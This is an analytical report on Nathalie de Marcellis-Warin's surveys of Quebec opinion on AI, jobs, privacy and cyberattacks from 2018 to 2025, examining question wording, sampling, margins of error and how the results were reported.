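# Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin's surveys of Quebec public opinion on artificial intelligence

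## Who runs the surveys and how they measure opinion

Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin is a professor at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school in the Canadian province of Quebec, and specializes in how people perceive risk. Since 2018 she and several colleagues have surveyed Quebecers about artificial intelligence (AI) and related digital technologies. In 2018 they asked the general public about AI and work, and in late 2024 they polled parents about AI in schools. They have also followed opinion on privacy and cyberattacks over several years. The team recruited respondents in quite different ways, so its percentages are not all equally reliable.

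### The researchers and their funders

De Marcellis-Warin holds a doctorate in management science, with a specialty in risk management and insurance, from the École normale supérieure de Cachan in France. She joined CIRANO in 2000, according to *Nathalie De Marcellis-Warin*, a profile on its website. CIRANO is a Montreal research centre on public policy and risk that links universities with companies and government departments. She became its president and chief executive in August 2016. CIRANO (2026) announced her appointment as head of IVADO, Montreal's Institute for Data Valorization, from 1 September 2026. All the AI surveys date from her time as head of CIRANO.

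She is also scientific director for measurement tools, monitoring and surveys at Obvia, a Quebec observatory on the effects of AI and digital technology on society. An older biography, IVADO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, lists her as a co-founder of the observatory and a member of the committee behind the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI.

Ingrid Peignier, an engineer who directs projects and partnerships at CIRANO, is Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin's co-author on the CIRANO Barometer, a general survey of how Quebecers see risks to their society. Christophe Mondin, a research professional at CIRANO who also works for Obvia's survey team, wrote the parents' study with de Marcellis-Warin. Thierry Warin, a professor of international business at HEC Montréal, sat on that study's expert committee. He also wrote *Balancing risks and benefits* (2025) with de Marcellis-Warin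 and Daniel Kouloukoui, the first author. That study paired questionnaires with posts on X.

CIRANO is funded by members' fees, an infrastructure grant from the Quebec government, and the grants and contracts its researchers bring in. Its partners include the electricity utility Hydro-Québec, Bell Canada, the Bank of Canada, Quebec's finance ministry and the City of Montreal. In *Baromètre CIRANO 2025*, De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2025) thank these partners for their comments on the questionnaire and consult them on which issues to include, but take sole responsibility for the contents. Respondents rate their trust in a government that helps fund the centre, which raises an obvious concern about bias. The results do not look softened in the government's favour, since average trust in 2025 passed the midpoint of the scale on only five of 57 issues. Any effect of the funding is probably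 on the choice of questions.

Quebec's education ministry commissioned the parents' survey, and ministry staff helped check the questionnaire (de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin, 2025, *Intelligence artificielle en milieu scolaire*). The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, supported the work financially.

### From acceptability to a questionnaire

The surveys are based on the idea of social acceptability (*acceptabilité sociale*), the public's collective judgment of whether a technology or project is legitimate and worth having. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin name four factors that shape it: perceived benefits, perceived risks, trust in the people and institutions involved, and the sources people get their information from. People accept a technology if they think its benefits outweigh its risks, and trust and communication affect that judgment.

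The surveys measure perceptions. Perceived risk is a person's own judgment of how likely a harm is, how serious it would be and how far anyone can control it. It may be much higher or lower than the measured risk. It varies with the hazard, including whether it is new or could be catastrophic, and with the person's experience, knowledge and values.

De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call trust the keystone of acceptability in the model, because a parent who distrusts the school system may find even strict data rules inadequate and may think openness about those rules is just for show. Bad information can confuse people or make them more optimistic than the real risks warrant.

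The Barometer is older than the AI surveys. CIRANO ran it in 2011, 2012, 2013, 2016, 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2025, with extra thematic surveys in 2013 and 2015. CIRANO's profile of de Marcellis-Warin calls the project annual, but some years had no edition. CIRANO keeps most issues the same between editions so that it can compare years. It dropped nuclear power stations after Quebec's only one closed, then added four issues in 2025, including food prices and homelessness.

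Respondents first pick the one or two categories of risk, out of ten, that worry them most. Then come the questions that match the model. Translated from the 2025 questionnaire and slightly shortened, they run in this order:

- What is the level of risk for Quebec of each issue? There are five answers, from "negligible" to "very high", plus "don't know the level of risk".
- How large are the benefits for Quebec? Again five answers, from "not at all beneficial" to "very beneficial", plus "don't know". Benefits here mean things like wealth, jobs, productivity and quality of life.
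- You have just rated the risks and potential benefits; in the end (*au final*), which of these describes you best? The choices are "very favourable", "moderately favourable", "moderately opposed", "completely opposed" and "don't know".
- How much do you trust the government's management of the issue, meaning its capacity to protect the population's well-being, health, safety and interests? Five answers, from "no trust at all" to "complete trust", plus "no opinion".
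- How much do you use each of fourteen sources of information, from television to independent experts, and how far do you trust it?

Several details of the wording affect what the answers mean. The risk question is about Quebec, so someone can rate cyberattacks as a very high risk and still feel personally safe. The acceptability question has no neutral answer, and "moderately favourable" counts as favourable. "Government" covers both the provincial and federal governments, so the answers don't show which one people distrust. There is no question about trust in the companies that make a technology, which is a serious gap for AI. The parents' survey also leaves out these companies, covering teachers, schools and government institutions instead.

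The order of the questions also matters. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier find that the issues people accept are also those they consider more beneficial, and take this as proof that respondents answer coherently. But the acceptability question reminds people of the ratings they have just given, which encourages them to answer consistently. Some of the link between benefits and acceptance may therefore come from the questionnaire.

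It is also hard to test whether people weigh benefits against risks. A 4 for risk means "high" and a 4 for benefit means "somewhat beneficial", and there is no reason to think that the two cancel out. In 2025, immigration had an average risk score of 3.65 out of 5 and an average benefit score of 2.97. Subtracting one from the other would suggest that Quebecers rejected it, but 53% were favourable and 42% opposed. For some issues, de Marcellis-Warin and her colleagues have a better tool, a logit regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds that a person is favourable when the other factors stay fixed. In 2025 they chose their detailed topics from the economy, social issues and natural resources, and none from digital technology.

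In 2025, the researchers asked about risk and trust for all 57 issues, but about benefits and acceptability for only 22. They reasoned that people can't sensibly rate the benefits of a flood or a terrorist attack, or say whether they are in favour of one. This is reasonable, although the division isn't perfectly consistent, since public debt is among the 22. Of the issues relevant to AI, the use of connected devices (everyday objects linked to the internet, such as smart watches) gets all four ratings, while cyberattacks and the confidentiality of data online get only risk and trust. Because the data issue is framed as "confidentiality", respondents can't rate the benefits they receive in return for their personal data, such as free services.

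AI is not among the 57 issues. In 2018 de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier covered it in a separate case study attached to the Barometer. In 2025 they included eleven statements on generative AI, which produces text or images on request, but the published volume has no section on the answers.

### Who answers, and how precise the figures are

Léger, a Canadian polling firm, recruited the respondents to the 2025 Barometer from its online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It drew names at random within quotas for region, age and sex. Of the 1,624 people it contacted, 1,004 completed the questionnaire between 25 and 28 August 2025, in French or English, taking 27 minutes on average. This 61.8% participation rate overstates how willing the public is to take part, because everyone Léger contacted had already agreed to join a panel.

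The authors then weight the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the 2021 census on age, sex, region, mother tongue, education and the presence of children at home. Before weighting, people aged 75 and over made up 6.3% of respondents, against 12% of Quebec adults. Allophones, the Quebec term for people whose mother tongue is neither French nor English, were about 5% of the sample, or some 53 people, against 13.9% of the population. Each would have to count for about 2.6 people to bring the group up to its census share. Weighting corrects the group's share of the total, but it cannot supply the views of allophones who never join a panel, and it makes the result depend more on the few who did.

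How precise are the percentages? For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of respondents. With *n* = 1,004 this gives 3.1 points either way. If half the sample agrees with a statement, the true figure for the population would plausibly lie between 47% and 53%.

Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. Anglophones, people whose mother tongue is English, made up 9.6% of the 2025 sample (96 people), and the same formula gives them a margin of 10 points. For the 53 or so allophones, it is over 13. The gap between the 63% of anglophones and 45% of francophones who put economic and financial risks among their top personal worries is larger than the margin of error, but a gap of five or six points between the same two groups could easily be noise. The margin for a change between two editions of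 about 1,000 people each is about 4.4 points, since both figures are uncertain. Weighting widens all these margins somewhat.

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier report group differences as significant from the 90% level. At that threshold, a test comparing two groups that do not really differ will still find a significant difference one time in ten, though many researchers insist on one in twenty. With 57 issues and about ten background traits, some 570 comparisons are possible. If there were no real group differences, about 57 of these would still come out significant by chance, unless the analysts corrected for the number of tests. A single modest gap between men and women, or between Montreal and Quebec City, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference until it appears again in another edition.

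Strictly speaking, even the 3-point margin does not apply to the Barometer, because the formula assumes that respondents were chosen at random from the whole population, with every adult having a known probability of selection. Léger chose respondents at random only from its panel, so Quebecers who had never signed up could not be selected. In *Canadians’ Use and Views of AI Tools*, a March 2025 survey of 1,628 adults from the same panel, Léger states that a margin of error cannot apply to a non-probability sample, and gives the figure for a random sample of that size (2.43 points) only for comparison. The margins above are likewise best read as the minimum uncertainty in the results.

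Margins of error don't account for differences between people who join online panels and people who do not, or for the effects of a survey's timing. Panel differences may hardly matter for a question about road repairs, but they probably matter for AI, because people who rarely go online are unlikely to be in the panel and may well know less about AI or feel differently about it. As for timing, 82% of respondents saw energy prices as a high or very high risk in the summer of 2022, when petrol was around two dollars a litre, compared with 55% in 2025. A scandal over a data leak could similarly change answers to the questions on digital topics.

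The parents' survey has more than three times as many respondents as the Barometer, but a larger sample does not correct for skew. The parents' survey was open-link, so anyone who received the link could answer, and parents with strong views on AI had more reason to do so. The 2018 figures in the table come from *Baromètre CIRANO 2018 Étude de cas sur l’intelligence artificielle* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2018).

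| Study | Date | Respondents | Recruitment | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Barometer, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier | 5–10 April 2018 | 1,013 adults | Online sample, weighted to the census | General risks, with a case study on AI and work |
| Survey and social media study, Kouloukoui and colleagues | Published 2025; survey data from 2018 onward | 1,013 in 2018, plus posts on X | Questionnaires and automated analysis of posts | Privacy, cybersecurity, trust in government, connected devices |
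| Parents' survey, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin | October–December 2024 | 3,264 parents | Open link, passed on mainly by parents' associations | AI in schools |
| 2025 Barometer, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier | 25–28 August 2025 | 1,004 adults | Léger's online panel, with quotas and census weights | 57 issues, including connected devices, cyberattacks and data privacy |

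## What Quebecers said about AI and jobs in 2018

In April 2018, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier asked the 1,013 adults in that year's Barometer about AI and work. This was four and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public discussion of automation was mostly about robots in factories. The answers reflect that period and are a poor guide to what Quebecers think now.

Most Quebecers had heard of AI. *Baromètre CIRANO 2018* (De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2018) reports that 10% did not know at all what the term meant and 44% thought they knew. These figures are self-reported.

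### The definition respondents saw

The questionnaire also included a definition of AI, which de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier reproduce in their June 2018 slides. Translated, it defines AI as a computer program or robot "able to reflect and think for itself beyond its initial programming". The examples given are self-driving vehicles, robots that help doctors make decisions, and home automation devices such as smart watches and heating controlled from a phone.

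The two halves don't fit together. A phone-controlled thermostat does not think for itself, and nothing on sale in 2018 did, in the usual sense of the words. Someone who took the first half seriously would picture a machine escaping its makers' control and so have reason to worry and to expect heavy job losses, while someone who went by the smart watch would picture a handy gadget that puts nobody out of work.

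The self-driving car was an unlucky example because, as De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier note, two fatal accidents involving such cars had happened in the United States a few days before the survey. They also found that people who opposed an increase in self-driving cars were more worried about AI (3.2 against 2.74 on a five-point scale) and less willing to hand some of their tasks to an AI or robot (40% against 70%). Since attitudes to the two are linked, news of the accidents could have temporarily raised worry about AI.

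The examples in the definition may have influenced people's answers. Asked which sectors would gain most from AI, 62% chose home automation, 60% manufacturing, 56% medicine and 39% transport. Three of these appear in the definition, and the fourth, manufacturing, fits the statements people rated, which all began "The development of artificial intelligence and robots…". Only 23% chose customer service, 19% banking and 14% insurance. People might have given the same ranking unprompted. To find out, the researchers would have had to show half the sample a different definition.

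### Other people's jobs and their own

Respondents rated thirteen statements on a five-point scale. The table merges the two points at each end, as the authors do. The middle answer, *moyennement d'accord* (roughly "moderately agree"), is closer to weak agreement than to neutrality.

| The development of AI and robots… | Agree | Moderately agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risks dehumanizing certain services | 65% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
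| will directly change many workers' tasks | 61% | 28% | 9% | 3% |
| risks making many workers lose their jobs | 53% | 29% | 15% | 3% |
| interests you | 45% | 34% | 19% | 2% |
| will make companies perform better | 42% | 34% | 17% | 7% |
| worries you collectively, for Quebec | 35% | 28% | 31% | 6% |
| worries you personally | 35% | 28% | 35% | 3% |
| will improve your daily life | 29% | 35% | 28% | 8% |
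| will directly change your tasks at work | 26% | 23% | 41% | 10% |
| is a positive development for society | 25% | 39% | 29% | 7% |
| will create jobs | 23% | 31% | 41% | 5% |
| is a solution to the current labour shortage | 21% | 34% | 38% | 7% |
| risks making you lose your job | 17% | 18% | 54% | 12% |

CIRANO's publicity emphasized the gap between Quebecers' concerns about workers in general and about themselves. The English version of its press release was titled *Quebecers are less worried about their own job*. About 53% expected many workers to lose their jobs (a 2025 publication gives a higher figure), but only 17% feared losing their own. The corresponding figures for changes in tasks were 61% and 26%.

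When asked directly about worry, 35% of respondents said they were worried for themselves and 35% said they were worried for Quebec. The gap between their answers about themselves and about Quebec was in what they expected to happen.

The two answers are compatible, and the gap between them need not come from optimism about one's own luck. Even a perfectly informed public would produce a large gap. If 17% of Quebec workers were going to lose their jobs to AI and everyone knew which ones, only that 17% would say they would lose their own jobs, but all workers could truthfully say that many would.

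Part of the gap probably also comes from respondents who had no job to lose. The sample covers all adults, including retired people and students, and the published results don't indicate that these groups were excluded. Of the thirteen statements, the two about the respondent's own work drew the most "don't know" answers (12% and 10%), as one would expect if some people felt the question didn't apply to them. If 40% of the sample had no job and none of them agreed, the 17% of the whole sample who agreed would be 28% of those with jobs, still well below 53%.

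Other explanations are plausible. People may learn about the labour market from the news but about their own job from doing it, and they know which parts of it would be hard to automate. The statements also set no date, so a worker of 60 could expect mass layoffs in twenty years and still feel safe.

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier had the data to check several of these ideas, since they knew each respondent's occupation and age and had asked about sources of information. They could have recalculated the figures for workers only, compared younger workers with older ones, and seen whether heavy news users showed a wider gap, but they published none of these breakdowns. Testing for optimism is harder because it requires an independent estimate of how exposed each job was, or a follow-up of the same people years later.

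### Who expected what

The authors give figures only for differences they found notable, so many cells below are empty.

| Group | AI will make companies perform better | AI could cost me my job | Willing to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 42% | 17% | 60–61% |
| Men | 51% | | 67% |
| Women | 34% | | 54% |
| Under 35 | 51% | | |
| Secondary diploma | | 20% | |
| College diploma | | 19% | |
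| University degree | | 11% | 68% (first degree), 71% (higher) |
| Family income under $40,000 | | | 54% |
| $40,000 to $80,000 | | | 63% |
| Over $80,000 | | | 71% |
| Manual and skilled trades workers | | 27% | 55% |
| Montreal area | 39% | 21% | |
| Quebec City area | 53% | | |
| Francophones | 45% | 15% | |
| Anglophones | 33% | 22% | |
| Allophones | 28% | | |

People whose highest diploma was from secondary school and people with family incomes under $40,000 were significantly more likely to worry about AI in general. People with family incomes under $80,000 were also more likely to fear losing their own jobs.

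How solid are these differences? The one between anglophones and francophones on job loss, 22% against 15%, is a good test case. For two independent groups the usual statistic is

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages, *p* is the percentage for both groups together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 95% level.

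The full 2018 report gives neither the number of anglophones surveyed nor a significance test for this gap. The 2025 edition surveyed 96 anglophones. If the 2018 survey had about 100 anglophones and 850 francophones, z would be 1.8, and a gap this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. It would be statistically significant at the 90% level used in the 2025 edition, but not at the more common 95% level.

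The survey may have included more than 100 anglophones. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier report p-values for two other differences between the language groups. Risks from technological innovations were among the main personal concerns of 16% of francophones and 8% of anglophones (p = 0.01), and technological risks were among those of 10% and 5% (p = 0.06). A sample with about 140 anglophones would produce both p-values, and would make the job-loss gap just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). These calculations treat the survey as a random sample and ignore weighting, which would weaken the result.

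So the gap is borderline, and with thirteen statements compared across groups, a few gaps like this would appear by chance. Anglophones are also concentrated around Montreal, where fear of job loss was higher in general (21%), so the difference may reflect place more than language. I would not base a policy on it. The 12-point language gap on company performance is more reliable, and so is the education gap on job loss. With only 250 people in each group, a difference of 20% against 11% would occur by chance about once in 200 times.

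### What people wanted from government

Respondents could pick several priorities for governments facing AI and robots:

- help employees who may be laid off because of new digital technologies: 54%
- protect personal data collected by connected devices and AI programs: 47%
- set ethical rules for the development of AI: 42%
- fund companies to train their employees: 34%
- inform the public better about the technologies and their advantages: 34%
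- invest in research on uses of AI: 25%
- set up digital education programs: 16%
- not intervene at all: 6%

In CIRANO's 2018 press release, *Intelligence artificielle*, Peignier describes support for helping laid-off workers as "totally independent" of income, region, occupation, education and language. That is too strong, because a survey of about 1,000 people can miss real differences. This one included so few anglophones and allophones that even an eight-point gap between language groups could go undetected. It is fair to conclude that support was broad, but it is less clear what people were supporting, since "help" could mean income, severance pay or a course.

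Respondents chose help for laid-off workers far more often than money for company training, and digital education ranked close to last. In the same press release, however, de Marcellis-Warin calls for a considerable effort in training, and the same argument appears in the slides.

The press release and full report say that 61% of Quebecers were willing to take a course to adapt. The slides give 60%, with 16% unsure, and rounding could explain the difference. Manual and skilled trades workers were the most afraid of losing their jobs (27%) and among the least willing to retrain (55%). People with postgraduate degrees were the most willing (71%). A policy that only offered courses would probably reach the people who needed them least. The question didn't specify the course's cost or length, or who would pay the worker's wages during it.

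### "More curious than worried"

De Marcellis-Warin concludes in the press release that Quebecers are "more curious than worried" (*plus curieux qu'inquiets*) about AI, based on 45% saying that AI interested them and 35% saying that it worried them. The ten-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

People can be both interested and worried. A welder who thinks a robot is coming for her job, for example, has good reason to be interested in robots. Many respondents may have agreed with both statements, but the authors do not publish how many did.

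The other results in the table are more negative than the slogan. The statement that drew the most agreement was that AI risks dehumanizing certain services, which the press release does not mention. Only 25% agreed that AI was a positive development for society, while 29% disagreed. More than twice as many expected heavy job losses as expected new jobs.

CIRANO also counts the middle answer as agreement when the result is favourable to AI. In its press release, it says a majority believed that AI would make companies perform better, "since only 17%" disagreed, but 42% agreed and 34% moderately agreed. Counted the same way, 63% of Quebecers were personally worried about AI, which would have required a different conclusion to the press release. A fairer summary is that people were interested in AI and expected it to disrupt work, but were not yet convinced it would do them much good.

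### From the survey to the 2023 consultation

Five years later, in April 2023, the Quebec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, its advisory council on innovation, to lead a public reflection on how to govern AI. De Marcellis-Warin was chosen to co-lead one of the expert groups, according to CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed as member of an expert committee on AI* (2023). Her group dealt with work and employment, and its other leader was Éric Gingras, president of the Centrale des syndicats du Québec (CSQ), a union federation, according to the Conseil's *Rapport d'activités préliminaire* (2023).

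The two consulted 26 people from unions, employers' groups, universities and companies, and held a workshop at CIRANO in June 2023. The notes are in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Les impacts de l'intelligence artificielle sur le travail et l'emploi* (2024). Participants said people had once expected automation to affect manual factory work, but generative AI now made changes to office jobs likely too. They would not predict the net effect on jobs. In a smaller discussion, one expert cited an International Labour Organization estimate that 5% of jobs were at risk and another cited a figure of 96% from an OpenAI study, though the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

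Participants agreed more readily on what to do. They wanted Quebec to update its labour laws and adopt a national policy on continuing education. They also brought up a right to work in French with AI tools and limits on how far employers can monitor staff. Some warned that rigid rules could discourage small firms from using AI at all.

*Prêt pour l'IA*, the council's final report (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024), turned much of this into advice to the government. Its third main recommendation is to revise labour law and social policy to keep up with AI, including the safety net for workers who cannot retrain. It also recommends a framework law on AI. Both proposals are consistent with what respondents wanted in 2018, when 54% favoured help for laid-off workers and 42% favoured ethical rules.

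The survey may not have shaped the advice. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy do not mention the Barometer in their executive summary or their section on workers, and it does not appear in the workshop notes. Unions would have asked for better protection even without a poll. The council sought the public's views through an open call that drew 422 valid submissions, but the respondents were self-selected. A new population survey would have been useful in 2023, because AI had changed considerably since the 2018 survey.

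### Unionized workers in 2025

A newer survey covers some of the same topics. A committee of eleven union organizations and a team of researchers surveyed 4,595 unionized workers under Obvia's auspices in the second half of 2025. Xavier Parent-Rocheleau, Vincent Pasquier and Julie Garneau summarize the results in Obvia's *L'IA et le travail au Québec* (2026). De Marcellis-Warin directs surveys at Obvia but did not write up this one.

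In the 2025 survey, 18% of respondents feared that AI would replace them. This figure is not comparable with the 17% found in 2018 because the samples differ. The 2018 sample was meant to represent all adults, working or not. The 2025 sample was non-probability and limited to union members, 68% of them women, with the public sector, health and education heavily represented. Many of these people have more job security than most. If the 2018 figure for people in work was closer to 28%, fear might have fallen, or unionized workers might simply feel safer, but the data can't show which.

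In both surveys, industrial or manual workers and people with less education were the most afraid. Their fear matched the common view in 2018 of which jobs machines would take, but by 2025 it no longer did. Parent-Rocheleau and co-authors point out that most forecasts now put office and skilled jobs at greater risk. Perhaps people's fear depends less on what AI can do than on how little say they have at work. The same workers were less informed about AI projects, less involved in them, and more exposed to software that monitors or coordinates their work.

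The 2025 survey also covers respondents' experience with AI at work, which the 2018 survey could not have done. Almost 60% of respondents used AI at work at least occasionally, mostly for minor tasks, and few reported deep changes to their jobs. Among regular users, 44% said it made them more productive and 26% said less productive. Only 12% agreed that employees had been consulted before AI was introduced.

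Unions used the results immediately. Eleven labour organizations, including Gingras's CSQ, call for stricter regulation of AI at work in *OBVIA report on AI in the workplace* (2026), a 7 May statement from the health workers' union FIQ. A month earlier, the CCTM (2026), a joint committee of unions and employers, had given Quebec's labour minister an opinion on the subject at the minister's request. The minister was still gathering advice more than two years after Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy urged a rapid start on labour law.

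## Privacy, cyberattacks and trust in government, 2018 to 2025

In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, Kouloukoui and colleagues combined the 2018 answers on AI and work with the 2021 Barometer, which had about 1,000 respondents, and some 7.5 million posts on Twitter (now X). They concluded that worry about AI was high and constant, that few people accepted connected devices, and that very few trusted the government to manage digital threats.

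Several of their percentages differ widely from those de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier had already published from the same surveys, mainly because the answers were grouped differently.

### How 53% became 82%

In 2018, 53.1% of respondents agreed or fully agreed that AI and robots risked making many workers lose their jobs, and another 28.7% chose the middle answer, "moderately agree". Kouloukoui and colleagues report the total, 81.8%, as 82%. They also include the middle answer in their figures of 86% for the dehumanization of services and 89% for changes in workers' tasks. The 89% should be 88%, because the exact figures, 60.8% and 27.6%, add up to 88.4%, but they were rounded before being added.

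The table compares the article's figures with the answers de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier published in 2018. "Clear answers" are the top two points of the five-point scale, except for connected devices, where the column shows only "very favourable".

| Subject | 2025 article | Clear answers, 2018 | Middle or "moderate" answer, 2018 | Sum, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks dehumanizing certain services | 86% | 65% | 21% | 86% |
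| AI risks making many workers lose their jobs | 82% | 53% | 29% | 82% |
| AI will change many workers' tasks | 89% | 61% | 28% | 88% |
| Data confidentiality is a risk for Quebec | 87% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| Cyberattacks are a risk for Quebec | 87% | 48% | 35% | 83% |
| Trust in government on cyberattacks | 12% | 10% | 31% | 41% |
| Trust in government on data confidentiality | 13% | 10% | 31% | 41% |
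| Favourable to connected devices | 23% | 21% | 44% | 65% |

The headline figures seem to mix two years. The first three rows match 2018 almost exactly, but the other five are each two to four points above a 2018 figure and probably come from the 2021 survey. *Baromètre CIRANO 2021* (De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2021) reports that 60% saw cyberattacks as a great or very great risk, which would match the article's 87% if another 27% chose "medium". The 2021 volume has chapters on technological innovations and on data online but none on AI, so the "constant" concern about job losses and dehumanized services may rest on the April 2018 survey alone.

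A bigger problem is that the cut-off changes from question to question. The middle answer counts as concern in questions about risk, but people who trust the government "moderately" are not counted as trusting it. The 23% figure for connected devices is close to the share who were "very favourable" in 2018, and it seems to leave out everyone who was "moderately favourable". The Barometer usually includes those people, and by that count 65% of Quebecers favoured the use of connected devices in 2018 and 26% opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with low acceptance. Support seems unlikely to have collapsed by 2021, because connected devices were still among the issues that respondents considered least risky.

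Either cut-off is defensible if it is used throughout. If the middle answers are counted, 82% of respondents in 2018 expected heavy job losses, but 64% called AI a positive development for society, 41% had at least moderate trust in the government on cyberattacks, and 65% were favourable to connected devices. Without the middle answers, the figures are 53%, 25%, 10% and 21%. Combining the risk figures from the first set with the trust and acceptance figures from the second makes the public look more alarmed than either set does alone.

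For job losses, 53% is a better headline figure than 82%, because readers told that 82% were concerned will not realize that this includes people in the middle. The full distribution is more informative than either figure, since it shows that 53% clearly expected heavy losses, while 15% did not expect them.

### Low trust, but not only on digital issues

In 2018, 53% of respondents had little or no trust in the government's management of cyberattacks, and the figure for data confidentiality was the same. Kouloukoui and colleagues call confidence on these two subjects remarkably low.

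In the 2018 Barometer, 10% of people clearly trusted the government on cyberattacks, close to the median of 13% across the 47 issues. The share was also 10% for climate change and for the state of the roads and bridges, and it was 5% for corruption. Vaccination, at 44%, was the only issue above 25%. Quebecers trusted the government a little less on digital threats than on a typical issue, but most of their distrust was not specific to those threats.

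If the article's 12% and 13% are from 2021, trust rose slightly from 10% in 2018. A change of less than about three points between two surveys of this size can easily be chance, so the safest reading is that trust hardly moved. The shift was clearer for connected devices, where the share with little or no trust in how the government managed them rose from 20% in 2016 to 28% in 2018.

Kouloukoui and colleagues recommend collaborative policies, a culture of responsibility and regulation that deals with new digital threats. The 2018 survey contains evidence of demand for this. In de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier's results, 47% made protecting personal data a priority for governments, more than four times the share who clearly trusted the government with data confidentiality. People may want the government to act on privacy because they think it has done a poor job so far.

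The data are of little use for choosing a policy. Respondents could choose "protect personal data" from a list, but not between a stricter law, a stronger regulator and heavier fines for companies. Low trust may be a reason to regulate, but it may also mean that people will not feel much safer once the government has done so.

### What 7.5 million posts can add

Kouloukoui and colleagues analysed the posts with natural language processing, which uses computers to sort large amounts of text, for example by counting frequent terms or classifying the tone of each message. The researchers report that X users raised ethical concerns and worried about the use of algorithms, and they call this a perceived "threat cloud".

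Posts have an advantage over a questionnaire because nobody prompted the people who wrote them. Those people can raise subjects that the researchers never thought to ask about, and question order cannot influence them. Posts also accumulate every day, while the Barometer had no edition between 2018 and 2021.

It is very unlikely that all the posts came from Quebec. The abstract mentions no search terms, languages or geographic limits, and the province had about 8.5 million inhabitants. A sample drawn only from Quebec would need almost one post on these subjects for every resident, including small children and the many adults who have never used X. The posts are better read as part of a much wider, probably international, conversation.

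Even posts known to come from Quebec would be hard to treat as public opinion. A few very active accounts write a large share of what appears on the platform, and some of them belong to companies, news outlets or automated programs. A security firm's advertisement that warns of cyberattacks, for example, adds to the count of worried posts even though its purpose is to sell a product. Collecting more posts doesn't solve this problem. The usual formula would give 7.5 million posts a margin of error of 0.04 points, but it assumes a random sample, and these posts were not drawn at random.

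Because the posts and the surveys cover different people, and probably different places, signs of concern about privacy and algorithms in one do not confirm those in the other. The posts are more useful as a source of questions for the next survey. Other researchers can start checking the results with Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin's *Replication Data for* (2025), a dataset in the public archive Harvard Dataverse.

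### Digital worries before ChatGPT

The clearest change between the two Barometers is in concern about cyberattacks. The share of respondents who saw them as a great or very great risk rose from 48% in 2018 to 60% in 2021, well beyond the margin of error. Over the same period, the share fell from 67% to 54% for corruption and from 48% to 31% for immigration, so general pessimism does not explain the rise. The pandemic is a more likely cause. Much of daily life had moved online by the time of the 2021 survey, which took place in August, days after Quebec stopped requiring people to work from home where they could.

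Worries about digital risks and about losing work to AI were concentrated in different groups. In 2018, 31% of science and technology workers put risks from technological innovations among their two main personal concerns, compared with 9% of manual workers, the group most afraid of losing work to AI. The category is broad and includes genetically modified food as well as viruses and identity theft. Overall, 15% of respondents named technological innovations as a main concern for themselves and only 7% as one for Quebec, whereas on jobs they worried more for society than for themselves.

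In 2018, francophones were twice as likely as anglophones to name this category among their personal concerns. In 2021, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier again found a link with having French as a mother tongue, this time in a logit regression. Because the difference appeared in both surveys and remained after controlling for other traits, it deserves more confidence than most of the subgroup results in the Barometer. The same regression gives an odds ratio of 0.533 for women, so their odds of naming the category were about half those of otherwise similar men. If 20% of such men named it, about 12% of the women would.

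Questions about connected devices, cyberattacks and data confidentiality are only partial proxies for opinion on AI. Many smart watches and heating controls use little or no AI, and criminals stole identities long before they used AI. Confidentiality is the closest of the three, because companies train and run AI systems on large amounts of personal data, but people may also be thinking of a photo album or a bank file when they answer.

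Small differences in framing also affect the results. In 2018, 26% of respondents saw a great or very great risk in the use of connected devices, while 55% saw that level of risk in the confidentiality of data online or collected through those devices. If a researcher used one of these questions as a stand-in for AI, how worried the public appeared would depend on which one they chose.

The three issues provide a baseline. Worry about cyberattacks was rising, and trust in the government was already low, before generative AI reached the public in late 2022. Any later rise in worry could therefore be a continuation of the earlier trend. Answers on these issues cannot show what people think of machines making decisions about them, of the companies that build AI, or of humans losing control over it. None of the thirteen AI statements from 2018 covered loss of control either.

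The 2025 Barometer again included the three issues, but de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier left them out of its summary, which is mostly about the cost of living, health care, housing, immigration and natural resources. This choice of emphasis does not mean that people had stopped worrying about them. The summary does include one result relevant to AI, which is that fewer than half of Quebecers felt able to identify disinformation.

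### What a survey on generative AI found in 2025

Université Laval's NETendances surveys, which track the use of digital technology in Quebec, offer the best comparison for direct questions about AI. *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) covers 993 adult internet users surveyed through an online panel in October 2025. By then, 52% of internet users had tried generative AI, up from 33% a year earlier. The Quebec government and Hydro-Québec fund the survey.

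The 924 respondents who knew of the technology could pick their main fears from a list, and 90% picked at least one. The average was 5.5 fears. Fraud and cybercrime came first (58%), then fake news (57%) and a loss of human skills (50%). Results for some other fears are available only separately for users and non-users, so the figures marked "about" in the table are averages of the two, weighted by group size.

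| Subject | Barometer | NETendances, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in general | 53% agreed that many workers risked losing theirs (2018) | About 40% feared fewer jobs in some sectors |
| Own job | 17% agreed that they risked losing it (2018, all adults) | 6% of workers and students said it could disappear within three years |
| Personal data | 55% saw a great or very great risk for Quebec (2018) | About 50% feared for the security of personal data |
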